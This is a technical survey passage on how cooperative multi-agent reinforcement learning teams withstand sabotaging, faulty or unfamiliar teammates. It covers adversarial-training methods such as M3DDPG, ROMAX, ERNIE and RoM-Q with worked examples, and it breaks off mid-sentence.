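# Robustness of cooperating agents to unpredictable or worst-case allies in multi-agent reinforcement learning

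## How one changed teammate can undo a trained team

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to do a task together. They share an environment and a single reward. Researchers have applied it to traffic lights, power networks, drones and robot swarms, though they test most of their methods in simulated games. Agents that learn together come to rely on one another, so a team that performs almost perfectly in training may collapse when one member breaks down or makes mistakes, or when an attacker takes control of it.

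The usual remedy is to train agents alongside teammates that do as much harm as they can. Other methods teach agents to identify which teammates they can trust, limit how strongly each agent's behaviour depends on the rest of the team, or train agents with a range of plausible partners.

### How a team learns

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has seen and done so far into its next action, or into probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. Training adjusts the policies to raise the expected return.

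The standard model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. As Amato (2024) sets out in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, it has these parts:

- a set of $N$ agents, each with its own set of actions;
- a set of states $s$ that the world can be in;
- a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of each next state when the agents take the joint action $a$;
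- one reward function $R(s, a)$ for the whole team;
- a set of observations for each agent, with the probability of each observation;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, or a fixed number of steps.

At every step all the agents act at once. Each has only its own history $h_i$ of observations and actions to go on, and none sees the full state. The joint policy is the product of the individual policies, and its value is the expected return:

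$$\pi(a \mid h) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i), \qquad V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

Private histories make the problem very hard. A single agent that sees everything can compute its best policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, but solving a Dec-POMDP exactly takes what Amato calls essentially doubly exponential effort. Practitioners therefore approximate solutions with neural networks, and no known MARL algorithm is guaranteed to find the best joint policy under partial observation.

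Most methods combine centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm can use all agents' observations and actions, and even the true state. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own history alone. Three ordinary algorithms of this type serve as backbones, to which researchers add robustness methods. MADDPG trains each agent's policy with a centralised critic, a value estimator that takes all agents' actions as input and is used only during training. QMIX learns a value function for each agent and combines them into a team value that never falls when an individual value rises, so each agent can pick its own best action. MAPPO also uses a centralised critic, and it limits the size of each policy update to keep learning stable. MADDPG is no longer widely used, according to Amato, but it still appears in work on robustness.

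### Why teammates overfit to one another

A learning agent's teammates are part of its environment. The agent estimates an action's value from training episodes, so the estimate depends on how its teammates behaved in them. If a teammate always covers the left flank, the agent learns which actions work when that flank is covered and gets little experience of anything else.

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random seed, and then matched player 1 from one run with player 2 from another. In laser tag, a grid game that mixes cooperation with competition, the swap reduced reward by 34.2% on the smallest map and by 71.7% on the largest, where the agents could observe less of the game. In an apple-gathering game and a path-finding game, the reduction was 2.2%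 or less, presumably because those tasks need little coordination.

The loss can be even larger in Hanabi, a purely cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and share a limited number of hints. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports that agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partner, but 2.52 with partners from separate runs of the same method. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took it to mean "play your second card". Either convention would have worked if both agents had used it. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) again finds that established methods score high with training partners and poorly with others, this time in games of three to five players.

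Overfitting can also mean that a team never learns a skill it needs. *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (2022) tested StarCraft teams whose units failed at random. Under QMIX, the Stalkers, a type of combat unit, had learned only to attack continuously, which wins when enough of them are working but loses when some have crashed. Because this simple tactic already won in training, there was little reward to gain from learning another.

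### What a single compromised agent can do

*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) was the first robustness study of cooperative MARL. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a benchmark of small combat tasks, five agents trained with QMIX won about 99% of their games against an identical force controlled by the game. The researchers then froze four of the agents and trained a new policy for the fifth, a Stalker unit, to lower the team's reward. The team won none of 500 games, and its average reward fell from 20 to 9.4. The Stalker typically walked away from its team at the start, hid until the others were almost dead, and then moved towards the enemy to die as well.

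Adversarial behaviour accounts for only part of this loss. When the same Stalker acted at random, the team won 3.4% of its games and earned a reward of 11.1, so random behaviour alone produced about 84% of the loss in reward. This may be because four fighters are too few against five.

In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) turned one Marine in a trained team of eleven into a "traitor". Without a traitor, their teams won all 32 test games against eleven computer-controlled Marines. With one, the QMIX team won two games of 32 and the MAPPO team won none. On the original version of the map, teams trained with ten Marines beat eleven almost every time, so a team can win with one Marine fewer if it has trained that way. But the teams of eleven had always relied on an eleventh Marine, so this comparison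 cannot show how much of their losses came from the traitor's sabotage and how much from that dependence. Guo and colleagues do report that the traitor hid behind the others, and that its actions affected their decisions and led to their defeat.

An attacker may not need to control the agent directly. Lin and colleagues left the Stalker's policy in place and altered its observations so that it would choose the harmful actions itself. This cut the reward by 10.62, compared with 10.65 for the best attack with direct control.

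The same experiments show why the damage is hard to predict from the team's own value estimates. QMIX's team-value network is trained on the assumption that every agent picks its best action, so its predictions become inaccurate when one does not. Making the Stalker take the actions this network rated worst did less harm (a reward of 10.6) than using a policy trained to cause harm.

### The threat in symbols

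Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, write the threat as a vector $\varphi$ of $N$ zeros and ones. An entry $\varphi_i = 0$ marks agent $i$ as a defender, which still follows its trained policy $\pi_i$. An entry $\varphi_i = 1$ marks an attacker, whose policy $\pi_i^\alpha$ aims to minimise the team's return. Each such vector is one threat scenario: for a team of five, $(0,0,1,0,0)$ means that only the third agent is an attacker. The all-zero vector is ordinary teamwork, and the number of possible vectors doubles with each added agent. The team as a whole then behaves according to

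$$\hat\pi(a \mid h, \varphi) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \big[(1-\varphi_i)\,\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) + \varphi_i\,\pi_i^\alpha(a_i \mid h_i, \varphi)\big].$$

The defenders' policies stay frozen during the attack. Freezing fixes the rule and leaves the behaviour free to vary, because a defender still reacts to what it observes. The attackers have the same limited view and the same actions as the agents they replace, but they know $\varphi$ and the defenders do not. Their goal is

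$$\pi_\alpha^* \in \arg\min_{\pi_\alpha} V_{\pi,\pi_\alpha}(s, \varphi).$$

An attacker that learns in this way against defenders that have finished training is a test-time attacker. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same set-up, but also assumes that the scenario stays the same throughout an episode and contains only one attacker. In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" component is one that may fail in any way.

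For frozen defenders, a most harmful attacker always exists. The proof in Li, Guo and colleagues turns the attacker's problem into one that already has a known answer. Suppose agent $i$ is the only attacker. The others follow fixed rules, so from its position they are no different from weather or friction, and the proof folds them into the environment. The state becomes the state of the world together with the defenders' histories $h_{-i}$, and the attacker's action $a_i$ leads to the next state of the world with probability

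$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \Big[\prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid h_j)\Big]\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

A single attacker with reward $-R$ faces a POMDP, the single-agent version of a Dec-POMDP, so it has an optimal policy. Several attackers that share the reward $-R$ but each see only their own history face a Dec-POMDP, so they have an optimal joint policy.

In a small problem with two actions, two possible observations and three steps, an attacker can encounter $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$ different observation histories, which gives $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies. Two such attackers have $128^2 = 16{,}384$ pairs of policies, and both sets are finite, so each contains a most harmful choice.

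The attackers in experiments learn with the same approximate algorithms as the defenders, so they may miss the most damaging behaviour. A team's measured return under attack is therefore an optimistic estimate of its true worst case. Li, Xu and colleagues call their test attackers optimal, but a training run cannot show that no worse behaviour exists.

### What the defenders maximise

For a given scenario, the max-min objective is

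$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi_\alpha} V_{\pi,\pi_\alpha}(s, \varphi).$$

The inner step of the calculation finds the attackers' most damaging reply to each candidate defender policy, and the return that results. The outer step then selects the candidate with the highest of these returns.

In practice the defenders do not know the scenario, and they also have to work well when nobody attacks. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore adopt a mixed objective, the normal return plus the average worst-case return:

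$$\max_\pi \Big( V_\pi(s) + \mathbb{E}_{\varphi \sim p}\big[\min_{\pi_\alpha} V_{\pi,\pi_\alpha}(s, \varphi)\big] \Big).$$

Here $p$ is a probability distribution over the scenarios that the defenders may face. The minimum is inside the average, so the attackers adapt their behaviour to each scenario. Halving the whole expression would not change which policy is best, so if $p$ covers only scenarios with an attacker, the mixed objective treats an attack as being as likely as a normal episode. That probability is high for most applications.

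Every Dec-POMDP has a deterministic optimal joint policy. Li, Guo and colleagues point out that this no longer holds when the team includes an attacker, because zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, may have no equilibrium without randomness. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can beat a predictable player every round, and an attacker can exploit a predictable defender in the same way.

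### Why the worst case became the standard target

The worst-case view is older than MARL. Control engineers using the $H_\infty$ approach judge a controller by the ratio of output energy to disturbance energy, roughly how far the system strays for a given amount of disturbance. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) still bases a training method on that ratio. Operations researchers developed robust Markov decision processes for a planner who knows the environment's probabilities only within a range and plans for the least favourable ones. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2020) explain in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* that such planning amounts to a zero-sum game against an adversary, often called "nature", that picks the worst model.

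Pinto and colleagues' *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) brought these ideas into deep reinforcement learning by having a second neural network play the role of nature and learn to disturb the first. *Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances* (2024) traces the motivation for this approach to $H_\infty$ control. Zhang and colleagues extended the worst-case treatment to several agents, but for uncertainty about rewards and dynamics, whereas in work on changed teammates the disturbance comes from a member of the team.

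What makes the worst case attractive is the guarantee. Let $v$ be the return of a defender policy against its most harmful attackers in scenario $\varphi$. Then for any behaviour $\pi'$ of the replaced agents,

$$V_{\pi,\pi'}(s, \varphi) \;\ge\; \min_{\pi_\alpha} V_{\pi,\pi_\alpha}(s, \varphi) = v.$$

The inequality is trivial, but it means that the team gets at least $v$ on average whether the changed agents are hostile, broken, confused or random, and nobody has to estimate how likely each kind of failure is. The guarantee holds only if $v$ is the true minimum, and only for the scenarios that the designer considered. If $v$ is very low, the guarantee may also be too weak to be useful. *Taming the Adversary* describes a further difficulty in control problems, where an adversary free to enlarge its disturbances can increase the cost function without limit and destabilise learning. Hostile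 teammates are more limited, since they can take only the actions available to the agents they replace.

### Attackers, faulty teammates and unfamiliar partners

The inequality does not distinguish between causes, but a defender often should. An attacker tries to lower the return. A faulty teammate, like the crashed Stalkers, deviates from its policy without a goal. An unfamiliar partner, like the Hanabi player who misread a hint, wants the same reward as everyone else but follows other conventions. Li, Guo and colleagues base the distinction on goals, noting that the agents' objectives do not conflict in ad hoc coordination, the field that studies unfamiliar partners.

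An agent should keep clear of an attacker, but cover for a crashed teammate and learn the habits of a well-meaning stranger. Across more than 82,000 experiments, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a policy that handles one kind of disturbance may fail on another. Lee and Panagou (2026) address a different problem in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where all the agents are assumed to cooperate but the messages they exchange during distributed training can be corrupted.

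### The lifting game

A small invented game shows what the max-min objective does to teamwork. Two agents can lift a heavy load together, which earns the team 10. An agent that tries to lift while its partner holds back earns the team 0. It can also leave the load and do a smaller job alone, which earns 4 whatever the partner does. For a defender that does not know whether its partner is sound, the team's return is:

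| Defender's choice | Partner lifts | Partner holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 10 | 0 |
| Work alone | 4 | 4 |

An attacker in the partner's place would hold back. The worst case is therefore 0 for lifting and 4 for working alone, so the max-min choice is to work alone. Randomising does not help, because a defender that lifts with probability $q$ earns $4(1-q)$ against a partner that holds back, which is highest at $q = 0$.

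The max-min answer is correct if the partner is an attacker, but the team scores 6 less if the partner would have lifted. The answer stays the same however rare attackers are, because the max-min objective does not include the probability of an attack. The mixed objective gives weight to normal play and favours lifting in this game, with $10 + 0$ against $4 + 4$. Li, Xu and colleagues see the same danger in full-sized problems, where agents may "not cooperate at all" when training treats every teammate as an attacker.

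## Treating every teammate as a possible attacker

A team of ten agents has 1,023 possible threat scenarios, one for each combination of one or more attackers. The form of worst-case training that needs the least computation avoids listing them all. It trains each agent as if all its teammates shifted their actions slightly in whichever direction harms that agent most. This takes one calculation per agent, so a team of ten needs ten in each round of updates.

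A short inequality explains why this covers every scenario. Let $\epsilon_j$ be the shift in partner $j$'s action, with a length of at most $\alpha$, and let $Q_i$ be the value of the resulting joint action for agent $i$. A scenario in which only some partners $S$ deviate is a special case in which the others shift by zero, and a minimum over more options is never higher:

$$\min_{\text{all partners shift}} Q_i \;\le\; \min_{\text{only those in } S \text{ shift}} Q_i .$$

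An agent that does well against the left-hand side therefore does at least as well in every scenario, provided that the shifts stay small. There is no need to train an attacker, because MADDPG's centralised critic already estimates the effect of changing a partner's action. Small shifts are also a realistic threat, because motors are imprecise and a partner that is still learning will act slightly differently after its next update.

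### M3DDPG and the single gradient step

Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, turned this idea into an algorithm called M3DDPG. It extends MADDPG, in which actions are continuous quantities such as a force in some direction. Agent $i$'s policy $\mu_i$, with parameters $\theta_i$, maps its observation $o_i$ to a single action. Its centralised critic is $Q_i(x, a_i, a_{-i})$, where $x$ is the joint observation and $a_{-i}$ the partners' actions. MADDPG adjusts $\theta_i$ to raise the critic's value. M3DDPG tries to raise the lowest value within a small ball around the partners' actions:

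$$\max_{\theta_i} \; \min_{\|\epsilon_j\| \le \alpha,\; j \ne i} \; Q_i\big(x, \mu_i(o_i), a_{-i} + \epsilon_{-i}\big).$$

The inner minimum is hard to find, because the critic is a neural network whose value may rise and fall many times inside the ball. A full search at every update would be too slow. Li, Wu and colleagues therefore treat the critic as a linear function close to the partners' current actions. A linear function falls fastest in the direction opposite to its gradient, so one step gives the estimated worst shift:

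$$\hat\epsilon_j = -\alpha \, \nabla_{a_j} Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N).$$

The same trick was already common in training image classifiers to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to their inputs. In M3DDPG the update for agent $i$ has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of recorded transitions, each with the joint observation $x$, the actions, the rewards and the next observation $x'$.
2. Compute everyone's next actions $a'$, and shift the partners' actions by one gradient step, $\hat\epsilon'$.
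3. Train the critic towards the target $y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'(x', a_i', a_{-i}' + \hat\epsilon_{-i}')$, where $Q_i'$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic.
4. Shift the partners' recorded actions by $\hat\epsilon$, and change the policy in the direction $\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\, \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_i, a_{-i} + \hat\epsilon_{-i})$, averaged over the batch.

The third step makes the harm accumulate, because the target includes a harmful shift at the next time step and a value that already reflects shifts at later ones. The critic therefore learns the return that agent $i$ would get if its partners did a little damage at every time step from then on.

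If $\alpha$ is zero, M3DDPG is the same as MADDPG. A very small $\alpha$ gives little protection, while a large one shifts the partners' actions to where the linear approximation is poor, and the agents may fail to learn. A fixed $\alpha$ also made training unstable, because the size of the gradients changes during training. Li, Wu and colleagues therefore divided the gradient by its length, so that every shift has length $\alpha$. For harder games they also scaled the shift to the size of the partner's action.

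The tests of M3DDPG used four simple two-dimensional games that mix cooperation with competition. In predator-prey, three slow agents chase a faster one. In covert communication, two agents exchange a message that a third tries to read. In the third game, two agents try to keep an opponent away from a landmark, and in the fourth, two agents try to hide from an opponent which of two landmarks is the target. In every game, the cooperating side scored highest when it was trained with M3DDPG and its opponent with MADDPG, and lowest when the methods were swapped.

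In a harder test, the researchers froze the cooperating side and trained a new opponent from scratch to minimise that side's reward. The M3DDPG teams again did better in all four games. The attacker was always on the other side, so the experiment shows robustness to a changed opponent but doesn't test what happens when a teammate turns against its team. Li, Wu and colleagues write that in mixed games one would ideally perturb only the competitors' actions, but they found that smaller perturbations to teammates' actions also helped.

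### Why an overestimate of the worst case guarantees nothing

A small example shows what one gradient step can miss. Suppose a partner's action is a number between −1 and 1, currently 0. For one of the defender's possible actions, the critic's value is piecewise linear in the partner's action, passing through the points (−1, 0), (−0.5, 6) and (1, 3).

At 0 the value is 5 and the slope is −2, so the value falls towards the right. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the step is $-0.25 \times (-2) = 0.5$, and the value at 0.5 is 4. A second step leads to the edge of the range at 1, where the value is 3. The true minimum is a value of 0 at −1, on the other side of the peak at −0.5, so downhill steps from 0 would never find it.

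Any point inside the range has a value at least as high as the minimum, so the gradient step gives either the minimum or an overestimate. Overestimates can mislead the outer maximisation. Suppose the defender also has a safe action, worth 3 whatever the partner does. The gradient step assigns 4 to the first action and 3 to the safe one, so training favours the first, even though its true worst case is 0. Raising an overestimate can also leave the true minimum unchanged, or even lower it.

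An underestimate avoids this problem because if $L$ never exceeds the true minimum $m$ and training raises $L$ to 3, then $m$ is at least 3. If $L$ is far below $m$, the defender may reject good actions, but the error cannot make a dangerous action look safe.

### ROMAX and the convex relaxation

Sun, Kim and How (2021), in *ROMAX*, replaced the gradient step with such a lower bound. The critic's hidden units are ReLUs, which output $\max(z, 0)$ for an input $z$. The kink at zero is what makes the critic's minimum hard to compute. If $z$ is known to lie between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the relaxation allows the output $v$ to be anything that satisfies

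$$v \ge 0, \qquad v \ge z, \qquad v \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

These three lines enclose a triangle that contains the ReLU's true curve. Since the lines are straight, replacing every ReLU with them turns the minimisation into a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently and exactly. The relaxed problem includes all the genuine possibilities and some impossible ones, so its minimum $\bar Q_i$ is never above the critic's true minimum.

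The critic in the example needs only one ReLU. For a partner's action $a$, its value is $12(a+1) - 14\max(a + 0.5,\, 0)$. The ReLU's input runs from −0.5 to 1.5, so the triangle's upper edge is $v \le 0.75(a+1)$. The lowest relaxed value for each $a$ is then

$$12(a+1) - 14 \times 0.75(a+1) = 1.5(a+1),$$

which reaches its minimum of 0 at $a = -1$. Here the bound is exact, and a defender that maximises it picks the safe action.

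In a deep network, the input ranges of the later units are estimates, and wider ranges make the bound looser. If the ReLU's input in the example were known only to lie between −1 and 2, the linear program would return about −4.7, which is still a valid lower bound but far below the true value.

Sun and colleagues expected large gaps of this kind early in training, so ROMAX mixes the bound with the ordinary value, using a weight $\kappa$ between 0 and 1:

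$$\max_{\theta_i} \Big[(1 - \kappa)\, Q_i(x, a_i, a_{-i}) + \kappa\, \bar Q_i(x, a_i, a_{-i}^*)\Big].$$

Here $a_{-i}^*$ is the partners' worst joint action in the relaxed problem, and the critic's training target contains the same mixture. The implementation computes $\bar Q_i$ as a weighted average of the lower bounds from two fast methods, which is itself a lower bound. This calculation added little to the training time.

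The mixture is no longer a lower bound. In the example, the risky action scores $5(1-\kappa)$ and the safe one scores 3, so ROMAX ranks the safe action higher only if $\kappa$ is above 0.4. Li, Xu and colleagues later tested ROMAX with MADDPG, setting $\kappa$ to 0.1 in StarCraft and 0.01 in a robot task. Even with $\kappa = 1$, the certificate would apply only to the critic's estimate, which can differ from the actual return, and only to partner actions inside the chosen ball.

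Sun and colleagues compared the methods in predator-prey and physical deception, the game with the hidden target. They matched each side against opponents from all three methods, using five training runs of each. The scores below are rewards per step, summed over the three opponent types, and higher is better.

| Side | MADDPG | M3DDPG | ROMAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three predators | 0.17 | 0.51 | 1.12 |
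| One prey | −2.36 | −2.05 | −1.17 |
| Two deceivers | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| One opponent of the deceivers | −2.30 | −2.40 | −1.70 |

ROMAX scored best in all four roles, but only the predators and the deceivers have teammates, and the deceivers' gain is well within the margin of error. The predators' gain is large, but each predator trained against shifts in both the prey's actions and its teammates' actions, and the scores do not show how much each contributed. In a further test, the single prey was frozen and new predators were trained against it. The prey did best with ROMAX, while M3DDPG was about level with MADDPG.

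Sun and colleagues suspect that M3DDPG's step size caused its weak results, since a value tuned for one game may not suit another. ROMAX has no step size, but the designer still has to choose the ball's radius and the weight $\kappa$.

### ERNIE and smooth policies

Another way to prepare for small deviations is to make sure that an agent never reacts violently to them. An agent whose output jumps when its input changes slightly can pass on one partner's error to the whole team, in a larger form. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, developed a framework called ERNIE that penalises such jumps. For agent $k$ with observation $o_k$, the penalty is

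$$R_k(o_k) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} D\big(\pi_k(o_k + \delta),\, \pi_k(o_k)\big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two outputs of the policy. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus $\lambda$ times the sum of these penalties. The result is a form of regularisation, with $\lambda$ setting the price of a sharp reaction.

The justification is a theorem about smooth policies. Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1, and that a change of size $d$ in the observation changes the action probabilities by at most $L d$ in total. If errors of size up to $\varepsilon$ then corrupt every observation, the return changes by no more than

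$$\frac{2 L \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound equals $20{,}000\, L\varepsilon$, while the returns of any two policies differ by at most 200. The theorem is therefore informative only if $L\varepsilon$ is below 0.01, meaning the errors barely alter what the agent does. The theorem also covers only observation errors, so the bound does not apply when a teammate behaves differently and thereby changes the actual state.

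A policy can be smooth without losing much performance in ordinary play. Bukharin and colleagues prove that if rewards and transitions change gradually with the state, some smooth policy comes arbitrarily close to optimal, though the closer it comes, the less smooth it may have to be. They acknowledge that real environments are not always smooth.

ERNIE searches for the worst $\delta$ with a few steps of gradient ascent, so it may miss the largest jump, just as M3DDPG may miss the lowest value. Alternating updates to the perturbation and the policy made training unstable, so the researchers set up the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and knows how the follower will respond. The policy is the leader, and its gradient accounts for how the perturbation would change in response.

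For teammates that misbehave outright there is a variant, ERNIE-A. It penalises the largest change in the team's estimated value $Q$ when up to $K$ agents switch to any other action:

$$R^A(s, a) = \max_{a' \text{ differs from } a \text{ in at most } K \text{ agents}} \big(Q(s, a) - Q(s, a')\big)^2 .$$

The algorithm tries every alternative action of every agent, keeps the change with the greatest effect, and repeats this until it has changed $K$ agents. In the experiments, $K = 1$ was enough. In the lifting game, the value of lifting drops from 10 to 0 when the partner holds back, which gives a penalty of 100, while working alone has no penalty. But the penalty applies to the critic's estimates, so training can reduce it by moving the estimates of 10 and 0 closer together. This makes the critic less accurate without reducing the dependence on the partner.

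Bukharin and colleagues ran their main experiments on a simulated grid of four traffic lights, training the agents under normal conditions and then testing them under changed ones. Added to COMA, an ordinary MARL algorithm, ERNIE raised the reward from −108.5 to −91.7 when cars drove at a different speed. It also raised the reward under the training conditions, from −94.0 to −78.4, so there was no sign that it made the agents too cautious. When the researchers copied the four trained agents across a grid of 36 lights, ERNIE raised the reward from −320.7 to −152.6 with another algorithm, QCOMBO, but with COMA it did slightly worse than no defence (−337.3 against −330.6).

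In the particle games, which included a fully cooperative one, ERNIE matched or beat MADDPG at every level of observation noise. In a test closer to a hostile teammate, the researchers made a randomly chosen traffic light take a harmful action at 3% or 5% of the time steps, and ERNIE-A kept a higher reward than the undefended agents. A light that follows its policy at least 95% of the time is still a much milder threat than an attacker in full control. ERNIE is still used as a baseline, for instance in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

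### Too pessimistic or too weak

Li, Xu and colleagues object that M3DDPG, ROMAX and ERNIE are bound to fail in one of two ways. Assuming large deviations makes the agents too cautious, as pure max-min training does, while assuming small ones leaves them unprepared for a teammate that does something entirely different.

In the lifting game, suppose training assumes that the partner's probability of lifting may fall from 1 to $1 - \alpha$. The worst-case value of lifting is then $10(1-\alpha)$, compared with 4 for working alone. The defender therefore lifts when $\alpha$ is below 0.6, which leaves it unprotected against a real attacker. When $\alpha$ is above 0.6, it works alone even with a sound partner. No value of $\alpha$ gives both protection and teamwork, because no action in the game offers both.

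Larger teams become overly cautious at lower failure probabilities, because all the partners can deviate at once. If ten agents must lift together and each of the other nine may fail with probability $\alpha = 0.1$, lifting has an expected value of $10 \times 0.9^9 \approx 3.9$, and the defender stops lifting. With a single partner and the same $\alpha$, the expected value would be 9.

Evidence of pessimism in trained agents comes from *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (Wang and Wu, 2019). In cooperative navigation, where a team has to cover a set of landmarks without colliding, M3DDPG scored below both MADDPG and Wang and Wu's own method, which learns several policies and chooses among them during play. They attribute M3DDPG's lower score to its unrealistic assumption that teammates are hostile. However, the environment also had three possible wind conditions,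 and they trained MADDPG on the average over these conditions but M3DDPG on the worst of them. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of assuming hostile teammates from the effect of training for the worst wind.

Li, Xu and colleagues give more direct evidence from fully cooperative tasks, where a large perturbation prevented M3DDPG from converging because the critic could no longer evaluate the current situation fairly. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a related failure in cooperative games, where naive adversarial training halts learning by giving agents an incentive to sabotage their own task.

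Defenders of the approach can reply that the perturbation size can be tuned. ERNIE's results partly support them, since it outperformed the undefended agents at every size Bukharin and colleagues tried in tests where car speeds changed. Li, Xu and colleagues also tuned M3DDPG, choosing the largest perturbation that still allowed the team to learn. This was only 0.003 in StarCraft, where they applied it to action probabilities, and 0.001 in a task where ten robots gather in one place. A compromised teammate can change an action's probability from 0 to 1, and the tuned methods did not withstand such attackers in their tests.

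In a more recent experiment, a tuned M3DDPG avoided pessimism but showed no clear benefit. In *SAJA*, Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025) used M3DDPG with a perturbation of 0.001 in a predator-prey game with three cooperating agents. Without an attack, the M3DDPG team earned 136.3 and the MADDPG team earned 134.6. When small, harmful changes to both observations and actions affected all three agents, the rewards fell to 127.4 and 127.3 respectively, so M3DDPG lost slightly more in percentage terms.

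Two details of this experiment limit what it shows about either side of the dilemma. Guo, Liu and Zhou kept only defended teams that scored about as well as the undefended ones or better, which excluded visibly pessimistic teams from the start. And M3DDPG prepares agents for changed actions, whereas this attack also corrupted what they observed. When the attack altered only the actions of one or two agents, M3DDPG lost about 2.4% of its reward and MADDPG between 3.4% and 4.3%. With all three agents under attack, M3DDPG lost more than MADDPG, 5.0% against 3.6%. These gaps are a few points of reward at most, while the reward typically varies by about 70 points between episodes.

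The objection applies less well to ERNIE-A. With $K = 1$, the method allows one teammate at a time to deviate by taking any action, so it assumes neither a hostile team nor a small shift. However, its penalty compares joint actions only at a single step, so it doesn't account for an attacker who spends a whole episode leading the team into a position from which it cannot recover.

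## Training against explicit attackers

The direct way to prepare a team for sabotage over a whole episode is to train it against attackers that are themselves trained to lower its return. Agents overfit to the teammates they train with, so this defence is limited by the attacks used in training.

*Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a StarCraft battle in which an attack forced a Marauder, a type of infantry unit, away from its team. Teammates trained with ordinary QMIX kept advancing without it, and the team suffered severe damage. Teammates trained against attackers fell back and waited for the Marauder to rejoin them.

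Every attacker takes training time, and a large team has too many possible sets of attackers to train against each at length. Methods differ mainly in how they choose which agents to compromise.

### Going through every set

The most thorough choice is to consider all the sets. Nisioti, Bloembergen and Kaisers (2021) do this in *Robust Multi-agent Q-learning in Cooperative Games with Adversaries*. Their algorithm, RoM-Q, extends Q-learning, which keeps a table of values $Q(s, a)$ for every joint action in every state and corrects it from experience. Suppose that $K$ of the $N$ agents are attackers, and let $c$ be one possible set of them. RoM-Q computes the value of a state as

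$$V(s) = \min_{c} \; \max_{\pi_{-c}} \; \min_{a_c} \sum_{a_{-c}} \pi_{-c}(a_{-c} \mid s)\, Q(s, a_c, a_{-c}).$$

For a given set $c$ of attackers, the two inner steps form a zero-sum game that a linear program solves exactly. The remaining agents choose probabilities for their joint actions, and the attackers reply with the most harmful actions. The outer minimum then selects the most damaging set.

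Nisioti and colleagues write that RoM-Q does not require simulated attacks during training. This is true of data collection, when no agent misbehaves. But each update computes an attack for every possible set of attackers, so later researchers are also right to class RoM-Q with the methods that enumerate threat scenarios. With three attackers among ten agents, each update needs 120 linear programs, and if every agent has five actions, each program involves nearly ten million joint actions. Nisioti and colleagues acknowledge how much computation this takes and suggest sampling the sets instead.

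RoM-Q can also overestimate a state's value because it chooses the defenders' policy after fixing the set $c$, as if the defenders knew who the attackers were. For example, suppose a defender has to follow one of two teammates, one of which is an attacker. Following the attacker earns 0 and following the other teammate earns 8. A defender that knows which teammate is the attacker earns 8 in either case, so RoM-Q gives the state a value of 8. A defender that doesn't know can guarantee only 4 on average, by tossing a coin. RoM-Q also stores the policy for only one of the two sets, so its defender would always follow the same teammate and earn 0 if that teammate were the attacker.

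This difficulty could not arise in the researchers' own test, which had two agents and one attacker. The agents were network nodes that processed incoming tasks. Each could hold three tasks, and at every step it could execute a task, pass one to the other node, or wait. A node earned 8 for each step without an overflow and lost 100 when it overflowed. Ordinary Q-learning kept both nodes nearly full because executing tasks reduced the reward, so an attacker could easily make them overflow. RoM-Q executed tasks more often and mostly stayed within capacity under attack. It earned the highest reward against every attack tested but gave up a little reward when there was no attack. The attack was short-sighted, choosing the nodes and actions that looked worst in the current state.

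Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2024) treat the same threat in a more general way in *Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents*. An attacker may corrupt any set of up to $k$ of $n$ agents after training and make them behave arbitrarily. The goal is what they call an adversarially robust Nash equilibrium, or ARNEQ. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. ARNEQ adapts this idea to agents that have to allow for corruption. For a team with a single reward, one natural way to write the condition is that no agent can raise

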